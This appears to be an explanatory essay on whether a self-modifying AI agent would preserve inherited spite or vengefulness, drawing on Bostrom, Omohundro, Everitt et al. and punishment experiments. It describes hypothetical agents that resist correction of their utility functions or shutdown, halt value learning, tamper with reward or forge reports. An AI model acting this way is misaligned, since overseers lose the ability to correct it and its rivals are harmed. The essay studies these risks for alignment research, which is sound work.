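# Would a self-modifying agent keep inherited spite and vengefulness?

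## What are spite and vengefulness, and what does it mean for an agent to keep them?

Spite and vengefulness are motives to harm others. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about what it wants, including a person or a sufficiently purposeful program. Humans have both motives, and an artificial agent could acquire them through training or, more directly, by being copied from a human brain. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that such a copy might inherit the person's motives. People find it hard to change their motives, and someone ashamed of bearing grudges can work on it for years with mixed results. A highly capable program might find the vengeful motive in its own code and quickly remove it, or build a replacement for itself that never had it.

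Whether a self-modifying agent would want to keep its spite and vengefulness depends a good deal on which motives it inherited, because several different motives can produce the same hostile-looking behaviour.

### Spite and its neighbours

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate what other agents want, meaning that it wants the harm for its own sake. Since the motive can be conditional, the definition includes agents that are peaceful nearly all the time.

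Macé and colleagues distinguish general spite, vengefulness and group-specific spite. An agent with general spite values frustrating others, whoever they are. This is rare in people. A vengeful agent values harming those it believes have wronged it or broken a norm, and vengefulness is common throughout human life. Group-specific spite targets anyone associated with a particular group. Macé and colleagues consider it more widespread in people than general spite, and note that it seems to have played a large part in historical genocides.

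Strictly speaking, all three concern what the victim wants rather than what the victim feels. A spiteful agent wants its rival to fail and could be content if the rival never found out, whereas a sadist wants others to suffer.

Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan for empirical work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (a research group concerned with preventing suffering on an astronomical scale), proposes a behavioural standard for when a machine has such a preference. A system prefers a consequence if it picks the actions that it believes make that consequence more likely, and does so across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training. A single hostile reply from a chatbot doesn't meet this standard. Taylor also ties vengefulness to who the system believes wronged it, whether or not that belief is true.

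By contrast, a shop owner might prosecute every shoplifter, even when the lawyer costs more than the stolen shirt, because she expects this to reduce theft. She has a retaliatory policy, which is a rule of harming attackers because of what the harm achieves. If someone offered to convince every would-be thief that she had prosecuted, without anybody going to court, she would gladly accept, while a vengeful owner would feel cheated.

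Indifference also differs from spite, though victims may not be able to tell the two apart. Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that a powerful enough chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and would steal resources, because both help it play more chess, and that it would not be particularly concerned about whom it hurt. These injuries are side effects. The robot would have no reason to refuse a harmless way of getting the same resources just as easily, whereas a spiteful robot would give up some resources to cause the harm.

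### Writing the motive down

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what an agent wants. Let $x$ stand for how much the agent gets of everything else it cares about, and $y$ for how far its rival gets what the rival wants. General spite is then a negative weight on $y$:

$$U = x - s\,y, \qquad s > 0$$

Economists have used functions of this shape for decades. In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine (1998) made each player's payoff linear in the player's own money and the opponent's. The weight on the opponent's money varies from person to person and can be altruistic or spiteful. He estimated the spread of weights from laboratory games, including the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. In Levine's model the weight also depends on what a player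 believes about the opponent's own weight, so people can be more spiteful toward opponents they believe are spiteful.

Vengefulness needs a switch:

$$U = x - v\,w\,y, \qquad v > 0$$

where $w = 1$ if the agent believes that this rival has wronged it and $w = 0$ otherwise. (For group-specific spite, let the switch depend on membership of the group.) While $w = 0$ the harm term vanishes, and the vengeful agent ranks outcomes exactly as an indifferent one does.

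The shop owner's utility function is $U = x$, with no term for her rival's losses. She punishes because she predicts that punishing will raise $x$ later, and she would stop if she no longer predicted this.

### Ends, means and rewriting

The weight $s$ or $v$ belongs to the agent's final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. Punishing is an instrumental goal for the shop owner, because she wants it only for what it brings about. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrate instrumental goals with chess, where a player wants to take the opponent's queen because that makes checkmate more likely. Bostrom says that an intelligent agent revises its instrumental goals all the time as it learns. But it has a standing reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since a future self with different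 final goals would pursue other things. He calls this goal-content integrity.

Self-modification is an agent's deliberate change to its own values or decision rules. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models it by splitting every action into two parts. One part affects the world. The other selects the agent's *policy* for the next step (the rule that determines what it does given what has happened so far) or, in a second version of the model, its next *utility function*. Removing the revenge term from $U$ changes the utility function, whereas adopting a rule of prosecuting shoplifters while leaving $U$ alone changes the policy.

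That distinction is clear in theory but hard to observe from outside. Everitt and colleagues observe that, for a standard agent that cannot modify itself, any policy is optimal for *some* utility function, namely one that assigns maximum utility to following that policy. So an observer who sees only a record of punishments cannot deduce whether the agent wanted them or was applying a rule.

Designing a successor also counts as self-modification. Omohundro imagines a system that engineers have given a revulsion against altering its own code. Such a system might build proxy agents to run the altered computations for it. A definition that covered only edits to the agent's own code would miss this.

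A trait is reflectively stable if an agent that has it, and could remove it, would choose to keep it. LessWrong's *Reflective stability* applies the idea to building successors as well as to self-editing, and requires more than the agent's approval of the trait. An agent that accepts any plan whose expected result is good enough would approve of building another agent like itself. But it might also approve of building one that always pursues the best result, if the expected result of doing so were good enough, so its standard is not reflectively stable. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips tries to build only agents that also care about paperclips, so its goal is stable.

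A trait can also last because the agent never examines it. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, describe a system that keeps acting on a high-level priority it would abandon if it examined that priority explicitly. They wrote that failures of this type were not obvious in the language models of the time. An agent that stays spiteful for years therefore counts as keeping its spite only if it has considered the spite and been able to change it.

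Nasty traits can be as stable as nice ones. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people killed and foresees what he would do after taking it. By the same reasoning, an agent that wants wrongdoers to suffer should refuse a pill that would make it forgiving. Yudkowsky's claim assumes that other things are equal, but they often won't be for a motive directed at rivals, because rivals may respond to the motive itself.

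### Four fates

An agent that inherits spite or vengefulness, and then gains the power to rewrite itself, could end up in any of these positions:

1. It keeps the trait as an end. The harm term stays in its utility function, and it passes the term on to its successors.
2. It deletes the trait and puts nothing in its place. Bostrom lists two reasons that could lead here: the agent may have a further final goal about what sort of agent to be (a compassionate one, say), or it may find that storing a part of its utility function costs more than the part is ever likely to matter.
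3. It deletes the trait and adopts a retaliatory policy. Attackers still suffer, but only because the agent calculates that a rule of harming them pays.
4. It deletes the trait and later adopts it again as an end. This sounds perverse, yet Omohundro counts it among the few exceptions to his rule that AI systems will preserve their utility functions: an agent might add a term that values costly retribution and then show the term to others, who would think twice about attacking.

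It is not obvious why an agent would go as far as the fourth, since a policy of retaliating seems to offer the same protection without a change of values. Miller and colleagues raise the puzzle in general form. If a new behaviour scores better by the agent's present standards, the agent could apparently adopt it and leave those standards alone. They answer that others may be able to observe at least part of the utility function and may react to what they see, in which case having the new values is itself useful. The agent still judges the change by its *current* function, so it adopts revenge as an end for reasons unrelated to revenge.

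A commenter on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* asked how spite could be both a commitment device and an intrinsic preference. Both can be true because selection can favour a preference for its usefulness, while the agent that ends up with the preference holds it as an end.

An agent that has deleted its vengefulness is hard to tell from one that has replaced it with a rule for retaliating, until someone harms them. Suppose two programs, A and B, each run a terminal in the same port, and both began with a desire for revenge. A only deleted the desire. B deleted it and wrote itself a rule to shut out any shipping line that sabotages its cranes for a full year, however much it loses in fees. B announces its rule, and A announces the same one as a bluff. For six years nobody sabotages a crane, and the two terminals' records are identical. Then one shipping line cuts the crane cables at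 both. A repairs the damage and keeps doing business with the line for the fees, while B shuts the line out and loses them.

Until the cables went, nobody could have told the two programs apart by their conduct. A third terminal whose program had kept its vengefulness would have had the same six quiet years. Macé and colleagues notice a version of this problem in training. If agents learn to cooperate under a threat of permanent punishment for a single offence (game theorists call this a grim trigger), and the threat works, nobody ever carries it out, so training provides no opportunity to correct excessive harshness.

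### Why the answer matters

Macé and colleagues describe two ways spite could make the outcomes of advanced AI worse. It can make an agent more willing to fight, and it can lead the agent to pursue harm for its own sake.

Some invented numbers show how readiness to fight works. Two agents must divide 100 units of resources. If they fight, each wins with probability one half, the fighting destroys 40 units, and the winner takes the remaining 60. Each can therefore expect 30 from a fight. Without spite, either agent will accept any share above 30, which leaves a wide range of peaceful deals, from 30–70 to 70–30. Now give both of them $U = x - s\,y$ with $s = 0.5$. An even split is worth $50 - 25 = 25$ to each, and a fight $30 - 15 = 15$, so the felt cost of fighting instead of splitting evenly has dropped from 20 to 10. The difference between winning and losing has grown from 60 to 90, since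 the loser now also minds the winner's gains. Each agent holds out for at least

$$\frac{30 + 70s}{1 + s} \approx 43$$

units, and the range of deals that both prefer to war has shrunk from 40 units wide to about 13. At $s = 1$ only the exactly even split is left. Above that there is none.

Agents rarely know each other's limits, and the narrower the range of deals both would accept, the more easily an ambitious demand ends in a fight. Macé and colleagues add that spite doesn't by definition raise the expected losses from conflict. A rival that knows it faces a spiteful opponent may ask for less. A vengeful agent bargains like an indifferent one until it believes that somebody has wronged it. But conflict readily creates such beliefs, and the first blow may trigger a desire for revenge on both sides.

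The other danger is that an agent that values harm has a reason to cause it even without a dispute over resources. In a dispute, it still has a reason to continue after it has won, when an agent fighting for gain would have a reason to stop. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* now considers motives to create suffering outside conflict as well as within it. It says that if AI systems turn out misaligned (with goals their makers did not intend), indifferent ones would be preferable to actively malicious ones, and that powerful systems with malicious traits could bring about something significantly worse than the destruction of everything valuable.

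All this would be a reason to remove spite whenever it appears, but the case for acting early, while developers are still training a system, needs a further premise. Macé and colleagues expect what an agent wants to be "stickier" than the rest of its behaviour, since most agents will try to protect their own preferences from change. Developers who fail to give an AI the goals they intended might still make it less spiteful, and that improvement could last indefinitely. Taylor also thinks such work matters most for systems that would otherwise be misaligned, since a system that fully shared its operator's aims would probably remove the trait itself if the operator disapproved of it. None of them is confident that the plan would work on a misaligned system. For it to work, motives formed early in training have to shape the agent's later goals (how much they do is called path dependence), and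 those goals have to survive the agent's own revisions.

The value of removing spite early therefore depends largely on which of the four fates is most common. If capable agents keep whatever spite they start with, early removal could do lasting good. If they would delete it anyway, with or without putting a retaliatory policy in its place, early removal mostly improves safety until they would have done so. If they tend to adopt it again because it benefits them, it could return later even if developers remove every trace of it during training.

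## Why would an agent protect a wish to harm that it already has?

Omohundro (2007) predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to fill in a tax return, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. A vengeful agent could likewise have reason to protect its vengefulness without being fond of it.

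Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity breaks down into five steps:

1. The agent predicts what each available action would lead to, and scores the results with the utility function it has now.
2. Rewriting its own goals, or building a successor with different ones, is one of those actions, so the agent scores it in the same way.
3. A future self will act on the goals it has then.
4. A future self that no longer wants some outcome will usually do less to bring it about.
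5. By present standards, then, dropping the goal usually makes the future worse, and the agent has a reason to prevent the change.

If a vengeful agent became forgiving, its future self would be quite content, but the vengeful agent judges the change by whether the wrongdoer will be punished, not by how content it will be. The fourth step includes the word "usually" because the agent sometimes loses nothing by becoming forgiving, as when a court would punish the wrongdoer anyway and the agent doesn't care who does it.

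People don't seem to guard their goals like this. Bostrom suggests that we often let our values drift because we don't know precisely what they are. An agent that can read its own utility function knows what it would be giving up. Bostrom adds that we sometimes change our values on purpose. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake.

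Bostrom thinks that keeping the same goals may matter more to software than survival. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine has little reason to care about any one running copy. A vengeful program might let somebody erase it if a duplicate would carry on the grudge, but strongly resist an edit to the few lines that make it vengeful.

If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, even a very intelligent agent need not come to see revenge as pointless. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some richer sense, but he could still plan brilliantly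 around this indifference. An agent that uses resources to hurt someone who can never threaten it again may be irrational in the same sense, but that gives it no reason, by its own standards, to stop.

This applies only to final goals. The shop owner would stop prosecuting shoplifters as soon as she found that cameras worked better, because switching would serve her final goal of preventing theft.

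### What the agent would lose

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources and the utility function

$$U = x + 0.5h$$

where $x$ is the number of units it uses for its other purposes and $h$ is the harm it does to a rival. (This is general spite again, with the rival's losses counted up instead of its successes counted down.) The first 10 units that the agent spends on harm yield 3 units of harm each. After that the rival has nothing left within reach, and further spending yields none.

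Each of those first 10 units is worth 1.5 if the agent spends it on harm and 1 if it doesn't. If the agent keeps its spite, it will therefore spend 10 units on harm and use the other 90, which scores $90 + 15 = 105$. If it deletes its spite, its future self will use all 100 units and do no harm, which scores 100. The present agent scores both outcomes, so it keeps the spite unless it expects keeping it to have other effects that lower the score by more than 5.

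The future self without the spite would disagree, because it values only $x$, and by that measure deleting the spite scores 100 and keeping it scores 90. Neither self is mistaken, but only the present one makes the decision.

How hard the agent will resist losing its spite depends on how much harm its resources can buy and how much weight it gives that harm. If $n$ units can buy harm at a rate of $k$ per unit, and the agent gives harm a weight of $w$, deleting the wish lowers its score by $n(wk - 1)$, as long as that is positive. If all 100 units could buy harm at a rate of 3 and the weight were 0.5, the agent would spend everything on harming its rival, score 150, and give up as much as 50 of that to stay spiteful. If the weight were below one third, the agent would still wish its rival ill, but it would never spend anything on harm, so it would lose nothing by deleting the wish and have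 no reason to defend it.

The score of 105 already accounts for the 10 units spent on harm, so they can't be counted again as a reason to delete the spite. If hurting the rival would wreck something the agent values more, the agent can hold back that time and still keep its spite. An agent that calculates well therefore has no reason to delete a goal just because acting on it sometimes means losing other things it values. It would need a reason not to *have* the goal, whether or not it acts on it.

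### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may change its final goals on purpose, and they are all of this kind:

- Other agents can perceive its goals and infer how it will behave, so it may want goals that make a good impression.
- Others have preferences about what its goals are, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.
- It has a final goal about its own goals.
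- Part of its utility function costs too much to store for how rarely it is likely to matter.

A spiteful agent can have an extra reason to keep its spite. Most agents would frustrate other people's preferences only as a means to something else, but a spiteful agent values doing so for its own sake. If its rival longs for it to become peaceful, staying spiteful is itself a way to hurt the rival. If the rival's disappointment counts as 4 units of harm, keeping the spite scores 107.

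The need for storage counts against vengefulness in particular, because a vengeful agent may never have occasion for revenge. Let $p$ be the chance that somebody wrongs the agent and gives it the same opportunities for harm as before. If nobody does, the agent gets 100 with or without its vengefulness. Keeping the motive is therefore worth $5p$, or 0.05 units if the chance is one in a hundred. Vengefulness also takes more than one line of code, because the agent has to keep a record of who did what to it and check new dealings against that record. If this uses up more than 0.05 units, the agent should delete its vengefulness.

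Bostrom compares the storage a goal takes up with the chance that the goal will matter, but the comparison should also include how much it would matter. A one-in-a-hundred chance of revenge worth 5,000 units has an expected value of 50 units, and a powerful agent probably has memory to spare. The exception looks more relevant to an agent that runs vast numbers of small copies of itself, or one so secure that nobody could wrong it again. Even then, it might prefer to archive the motive with a short instruction to restore it after an attack, which would save most of the storage.

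An agent that dislikes being spiteful has a stronger reason to change. Suppose it loses $m$ units of utility for as long as it remains spiteful. Keeping the spite now scores $105 - m$, so the agent deletes the spite if $m$ is above 5 and keeps it if the shame is milder. The argument for protecting spite also applies to the shame, so the agent gains nothing by deleting the shame instead. Its future self would then harm the rival with a clear conscience, but the present agent objects just as much to being shamelessly spiteful, so this option also scores $105 - m$.

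Bostrom adds a more exotic case, an agent that follows evidential decision theory and so treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal towards them because this would be evidence that they had done likewise. Two near-identical spiteful agents could each have this reason to give up their spite. But Bostrom points out that an agent could get an equivalent result by always acting *as if* it had the new goal.

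### Which agents judge the future by their present goals?

The argument assumes that an agent scores the future with the goals it has now. Everitt and colleagues proved what happens with and without this assumption. They measured an agent's performance by its original utility function, and compared three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Which utility function scores the future? | Whose choices does it predict? | Attitude to changing its goals |
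|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present or its future self's | Seeks change |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present self's | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | Its future self's | Avoids harmful change |

The hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of $\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_{k+1}$, and the realistic agent maximises the expected value of $\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t$. Here $t$ is the present time step, $u_t$ is the agent's present utility function, $u_{k+1}$ is the one it has at the end of step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less.

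Utilities in this model lie between 0 and 1, so the hedonistic agent does best by adopting a function that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and types a command instead of a move, permanently setting its own utility to the maximum, so that it no longer needs to win. A spiteful agent of this type would similarly lose interest in harming anyone. It wouldn't necessarily be safe, since it might then care only about surviving to keep enjoying its score, and Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could be hard to stop.

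In the earlier example's choice between 105 and 100, the ignorant agent would wrongly predict that it will keep spending 10 units on harm after deleting its spite, because it forecasts the future with its current policy. Both options then seem worth 105, so the agent has no reason to prefer either and might delete the spite by accident.

Only the realistic agent reasons as Omohundro and Bostrom expect. Everitt and colleagues prove that if this agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will also act optimally by the original utility function. Their result covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily, while an earlier proof by Bill Hibbard showed only that *some* optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The agent can still make changes that don't worsen its performance by the original utility function, which could include deleting a spite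 so weak that it would never have affected the agent's choices.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that the agent knows what every change to itself would do and can make any change at any time. Everitt and colleagues admit that the second is an overestimate, though an agent that refrains from changing its goals when it could change anything should also refrain when it could change less. More importantly, the proof assumes what they call modification independence: how the world responds and how much utility the agent assigns to the result both depend on what the agent does in the world, and never on what it has rewritten in itself. This excludes Bostrom's exceptions, because in the model nobody reacts to the agent's goals, the agent has no preferences about them, and storing them uses no resources. The theorem therefore gives no evidence against those exceptions.

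The result is also limited to situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. An agent that never lends money could lose its readiness to punish defaulters without any change in what it does.

The guarantee also requires the agent to be perfectly rational. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that it fails for agents whose rationality is bounded. A capable but fallible agent could lose its spite, or make it worse, through an edit that it would have refused if it had foreseen the result. This seems more likely early on, before the agent is good at predicting itself.

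If a system comes close to the realistic agent, its makers may not be able to correct it. Everitt and colleagues note that it will resist its designers' attempts to fix a badly specified utility function. They add that if it is supposed to learn better values over time, and the learning works by changing its utility function, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. A system that picked up vengefulness partway through learning human values might try to stop learning at that point.

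The theorem does not cover one kind of cheating. The chess program might leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chessboard program to get the reward for winning without having won. Similarly, an agent whose utility depends on *reports* of its rival's suffering could forge the reports. Whether it would regard this as a success or a fraud depends on whether it wants the reports or the suffering itself.

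### Wanting harm and wanting relief

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. A woman may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then. If she doesn't, she loses nothing by not swimming. By contrast, someone who wants a sick stranger to recover wants it to happen whether or not she is still thinking about him.

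A commenter on the LessWrong post *To what degree do we have goals* similarly says he would refuse to press a button that removed his desire for peace on earth. But if he "wanted" heroin, he would gladly press a button that removed the craving and consider the problem solved.

A vengeful person might want the offender to suffer for its own sake, or might want relief from anger. Suppose two women whose brothers were murdered are each offered a treatment that would end her wish for the killer to suffer. One refuses because the killer would then get away with it, and the other accepts because her anger keeps her awake at night. The argument for goal-content integrity applies to the first woman. The second might be equally satisfied by revenge or by the treatment, and the treatment is easier.

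The earlier numbers can represent the second woman's case with a small change. Let

$$U = x - d\,(15 - 0.5h)$$

where $d = 1$ while the agent has the urge and $d = 0$ once the urge has gone. An unsatisfied urge costs 15, and 30 units of harm quiet it completely. If the agent keeps the urge and acts on it, it scores 90. If it keeps the urge and holds back, it scores 85. Deleting the urge scores 100, so the agent should delete it at once.

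While $d$ is fixed at 1, this function equals $x + 0.5h - 15$. That is the original function minus a constant, so it ranks every action the same way. The two agents would act identically, and cause the same harm, until they gained the ability to edit themselves, at which point one would protect its spite and the other would remove it.

A desire that is conditional on its own persistence, like the desire to swim, gives the agent no reason to object to its deletion or to seek it. The agent would then decide on other grounds, such as the 10 units it would save by leaving its rival alone.

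### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan and colleagues call this means-rationality and distinguish it from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. People who think that a superintelligent system could have almost any final goal can't assume it would be ends-rational, so their case for goal preservation has to rest on means-rationality.

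Suppose that on Monday a vengeful agent deletes its wish to punish a saboteur, and on Tuesday it gets the chance to punish him but doesn't. Southan and colleagues would ask when the agent failed to take a required means to a goal it had at the time. It had the goal on Monday but had not yet failed to achieve it. By the time it let the saboteur go free on Tuesday, it no longer wanted him punished.

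Southan, answering critics of the paper on LessWrong, said that preserving a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational. The paper argues only that an agent that abandoned its goals would not be making an instrumental mistake. It doesn't predict that agents will abandon them.

One critic replied with an example adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days, and she knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up something necessary for getting one. On this view, an agent is means-irrational as soon as it neglects a necessary means to its goal.

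Southan and colleagues had anticipated this. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to make sure now that it will later lack the means to its goal. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have that goal when it fails to achieve it.

The critic seems to be right about any agent whose desire is unconditional in Parfit's sense. Marian wants a blue wall whether or not she still wants one on the second day. Likewise, the function $x + 0.5h$ has no term for whether the agent will still care, so the harm that its future self fails to do counts as a loss today. Southan suggested in the discussion that an agent might evaluate the future by its current goal and yet regard failure as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has that goal. Such an agent's desire is conditional. The timing problem is a real gap in the argument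 for agents with conditional desires, and the defenders of goal preservation haven't shown that every agent's desires are unconditional.

One can also resist the objection without settling when Marian goes wrong. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone may be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment within it. Neither was writing about the timing problem, but if Tenenbaum is right, failing to find a moment of irrationality on Monday or Tuesday would not show that the agent was rational.

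The dispute then depends on what AI systems will be like. Another commenter contrasted an agent that judges each moment by the goal it has at that moment with one that judges every moment by the goal it started with. Agents of the first type would immediately give themselves easy goals, and the commenter expected developers to build the second type, partly because people are roughly like that. Southan found this plausible but objected that the argument is narrower, because it depends on assumptions about how a particular system's desires work, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom hoped to cover any likely superintelligence. The narrower argument is enough to explain why a spiteful agent copied from a human brain would protect its spite, if spiteful people want the harm to happen even if they later stop wanting it.

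Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* gives some independent support to the general claim that agents protect their existing desires. Gallow used decision theory to ask what instrumental rationality would favour in an agent whose desires were selected at random. His analysis didn't support most of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, but he did find a bias towards preserving one's desires. This is only a bias, so an agent with a special reason to change its desires might still do so.

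Southan raised a further point that applies differently to vengefulness and general spite. Gandhi's refusal of the murder pill seems obviously right, perhaps partly because he believes killing is wrong. An agent with such a moral belief has a reason, apart from means-rationality, not to become someone who will violate it. Southan's point was that defenders of the general thesis can't rely on such beliefs. A vengeful agent may well have one, since it may believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that letting them off would be unjust. An agent that simply wants everyone else to fail probably has no comparable belief.

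### Agents that want many things

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes an objection that doesn't depend on timing. It concerns the claim that AI systems will resist shutdown because survival would help them achieve their goals. An agent may have many final goals, he says, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, may conflict with survival. Showing that survival serves one goal therefore doesn't show that it serves all of them taken together. To predict what the agent will do, one has to know its goals, how much weight each has, and the rule it uses to balance them.

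The same applies to preserving a goal. Keeping spite serves spite, but the agent may care about much else. The reply is that the agent should score the change with its *whole* utility function, as in the calculation of 105 against 100, which counted resources as well as harm. Thorstad's point still matters, because other goals could change the total. Suppose the agent also values its rival's trust at 8 units, and would lose that trust merely by being spiteful. Keeping the spite now scores 97 against 100, so the agent deletes it.

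Other additions would make the spite harmless without giving the agent a reason to remove it. Suppose the agent also had some sympathy for its rival, which counted against harm with a weight of 0.3. The net weight on harm would then be 0.2, too low to justify what the agent would have to give up to cause it. The agent would leave its rival alone, and so would its future self, with or without the spite. Keeping the spite and removing it would therefore both score 100.

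This all assumes that the agent gives each of its desires a settled weight. An agent copied from a human brain might want revenge on some days and be ashamed of that desire on others, with no fixed rule for deciding between the two attitudes.

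## Is an inherited urge to retaliate an end in itself or a means?

Goal-content integrity applies only to final goals. An agent that retaliates to stay safe will stop once it finds an easier way to be safe, as the shop owner would. The argument that spite will last therefore depends on whether the urge the agent inherited, from a human brain or from its training, is an end or a means.

### Evolved for deterrence

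A common explanation of revenge is that it deters attacks. If aggressors tended to leave our vengeful ancestors alone, and those ancestors had more surviving children as a result, that would explain why people are vengeful now. But it wouldn't follow that an avenger wants revenge as a means of deterring anybody. The taste for sweet food probably spread because sugar supplies energy, yet people happily drink diet soda for its sweetness, even though it supplies almost no energy.

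Indirect evolutionary game theory distinguishes an agent's preferences from the standard by which they are selected. In its models, each agent does whatever best satisfies its own preferences, and selection then favours the preferences whose owners do best by that standard. Macé and colleagues compare the preferences to the "inner objective" that an AI system ends up with, and the standard to the "outer objective" that its training rewards. A program copied from a vengeful person's brain would get that person's preferences, which would include a wish to deter only if the person had one.

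An urge to punish can even respond to signs that punishment would be useful and still be an end in itself. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) studied people who could punish someone for mistreating a third party. When the punishers didn't know how that person would treat them, they inferred it from how he treated others, and these inferences predicted whether they punished. When they did know, how he treated them drove the punishment. Krasnow and colleagues conclude that the psychology of punishment evolved to defend personal interests. But in the function $U = x - v\,w\,y$, their result could be entirely about the switch $w$. The wish for harm may be activated mainly when an offender looks like a threat to the punisher, and still be a wish for harm for its own sake.

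### What people attend to when they punish

Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), in *Revenge*, reviewed research on why people take revenge. They find a logic to revenge that helps explain why it evolved, but they doubt that avengers usually have deterrence in mind. People do mention deterrence when asked to justify their revenge, but the review treats these answers as probable rationalisations, partly because people take revenge even on partners they know they won't meet again. It also notes that vengeful people often feel less safe than others. This seems weaker evidence against a deterrence motive, since someone who feels unsafe has more reason to want a deterrent.

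Sentencing experiments can test why people punish without relying on their own explanations. If investigators catch only one embezzler in ten, an embezzler facing a ten-month sentence can expect to serve one month on average. Someone who sentences to deter should therefore be harsher when a crime is hard to detect, while someone who sentences by desert should consider only how bad the crime was. In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) gave 336 Princeton students short descriptions of crimes that differed in both respects. The recommended severity rose from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale when the crime was more blameworthy. It rose by only about 0.1, which was not statistically significant, when the crime was harder to detect or its punishment more widely publicised.

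In another of their studies, 351 students first rated how much effort a company should put into catching an embezzler and how much into preventing future cases. They rated prevention higher, by 5.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Yet when the same students chose a sentence, they again gave weight to how blameworthy the crime was and ignored how hard it was to detect.

This doesn't prove that people don't want to deter. Carlsmith and colleagues also asked 96 students to sentence an offender three times, first by their own judgment, then by desert and by deterrence, with both theories explained to them. The average severities were 3.8, 3.7 and 4.8. The students' own sentences were about as severe as their desert sentences, but when they tried to deter they became harsher, whether or not the crime was easy to detect. People who apply deterrence theory this badly when asked to might also apply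 it badly when they want to deter.

A better test is to take away the supposed benefit. Carlsmith and colleagues cite research in which people who believed in deterrence saw strong evidence that it didn't work, and their attitudes to capital punishment stayed the same. If they had valued execution only as a means of preventing murder, this evidence should have made it less attractive to them.

The risk of reoffending also seems to have little effect on how severely people punish. In two experiments, Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000, *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*) varied how serious an offence was and how likely the offender was to commit another. Participants gave harsher sentences for more serious offences, but not for offenders who were more likely to reoffend. The exception was a man whose violence was caused by a brain tumour; participants wanted to confine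 him for safety. So people can treat confinement as a means, but they seem to punish intentional crimes for a different reason.

Princeton students aren't typical of people in general, but *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found a similar mismatch in nationally representative samples. People supported deterrence-based laws in the abstract but rejected their consequences. Carlsmith had earlier told Science News, in *Why people punish*, that "people don't seem to know why they punish."

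### Strangers and secrets

Choosing a hypothetical sentence for an offender costs nothing, but punishing someone in a public goods game can cost money. Each player in such a game can pay into a pot that benefits the whole group, and free-riders profit from what the others pay in. Many versions then let players spend some of their own money to reduce a free-rider's earnings. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, review many of these experiments, including classic ones that reshuffle the groups so that a punisher doesn't meet the target again. People still pay to punish, even though only strangers could benefit if the free-rider starts contributing.

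Punishers might still hope to teach the free-rider a lesson for life outside the laboratory. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, ruled this out by making some of the punishment secret. In their game, two players could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee returned none, a quarter or half of it. One of the first two players then received another 5 francs and could spend it on punishment. Each 0.10 francs spent took 0.20 francs from the trustee.

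The 111 punishers, all men, each played 54 such games against different people. In the open games, the trustee would get a message revealing any punishment. In the hidden games he would not, and he couldn't work it out from his payment, because he didn't know how much he had started with. The punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this. In a further set of games, a computer decided how much the trustee returned, so he had done nothing wrong. Each possible motive predicts a different pattern of extra punishment for unfair returns:

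| Motive | Open | Hidden | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Retribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concern only with who gets how much | Yes | Yes | Yes |

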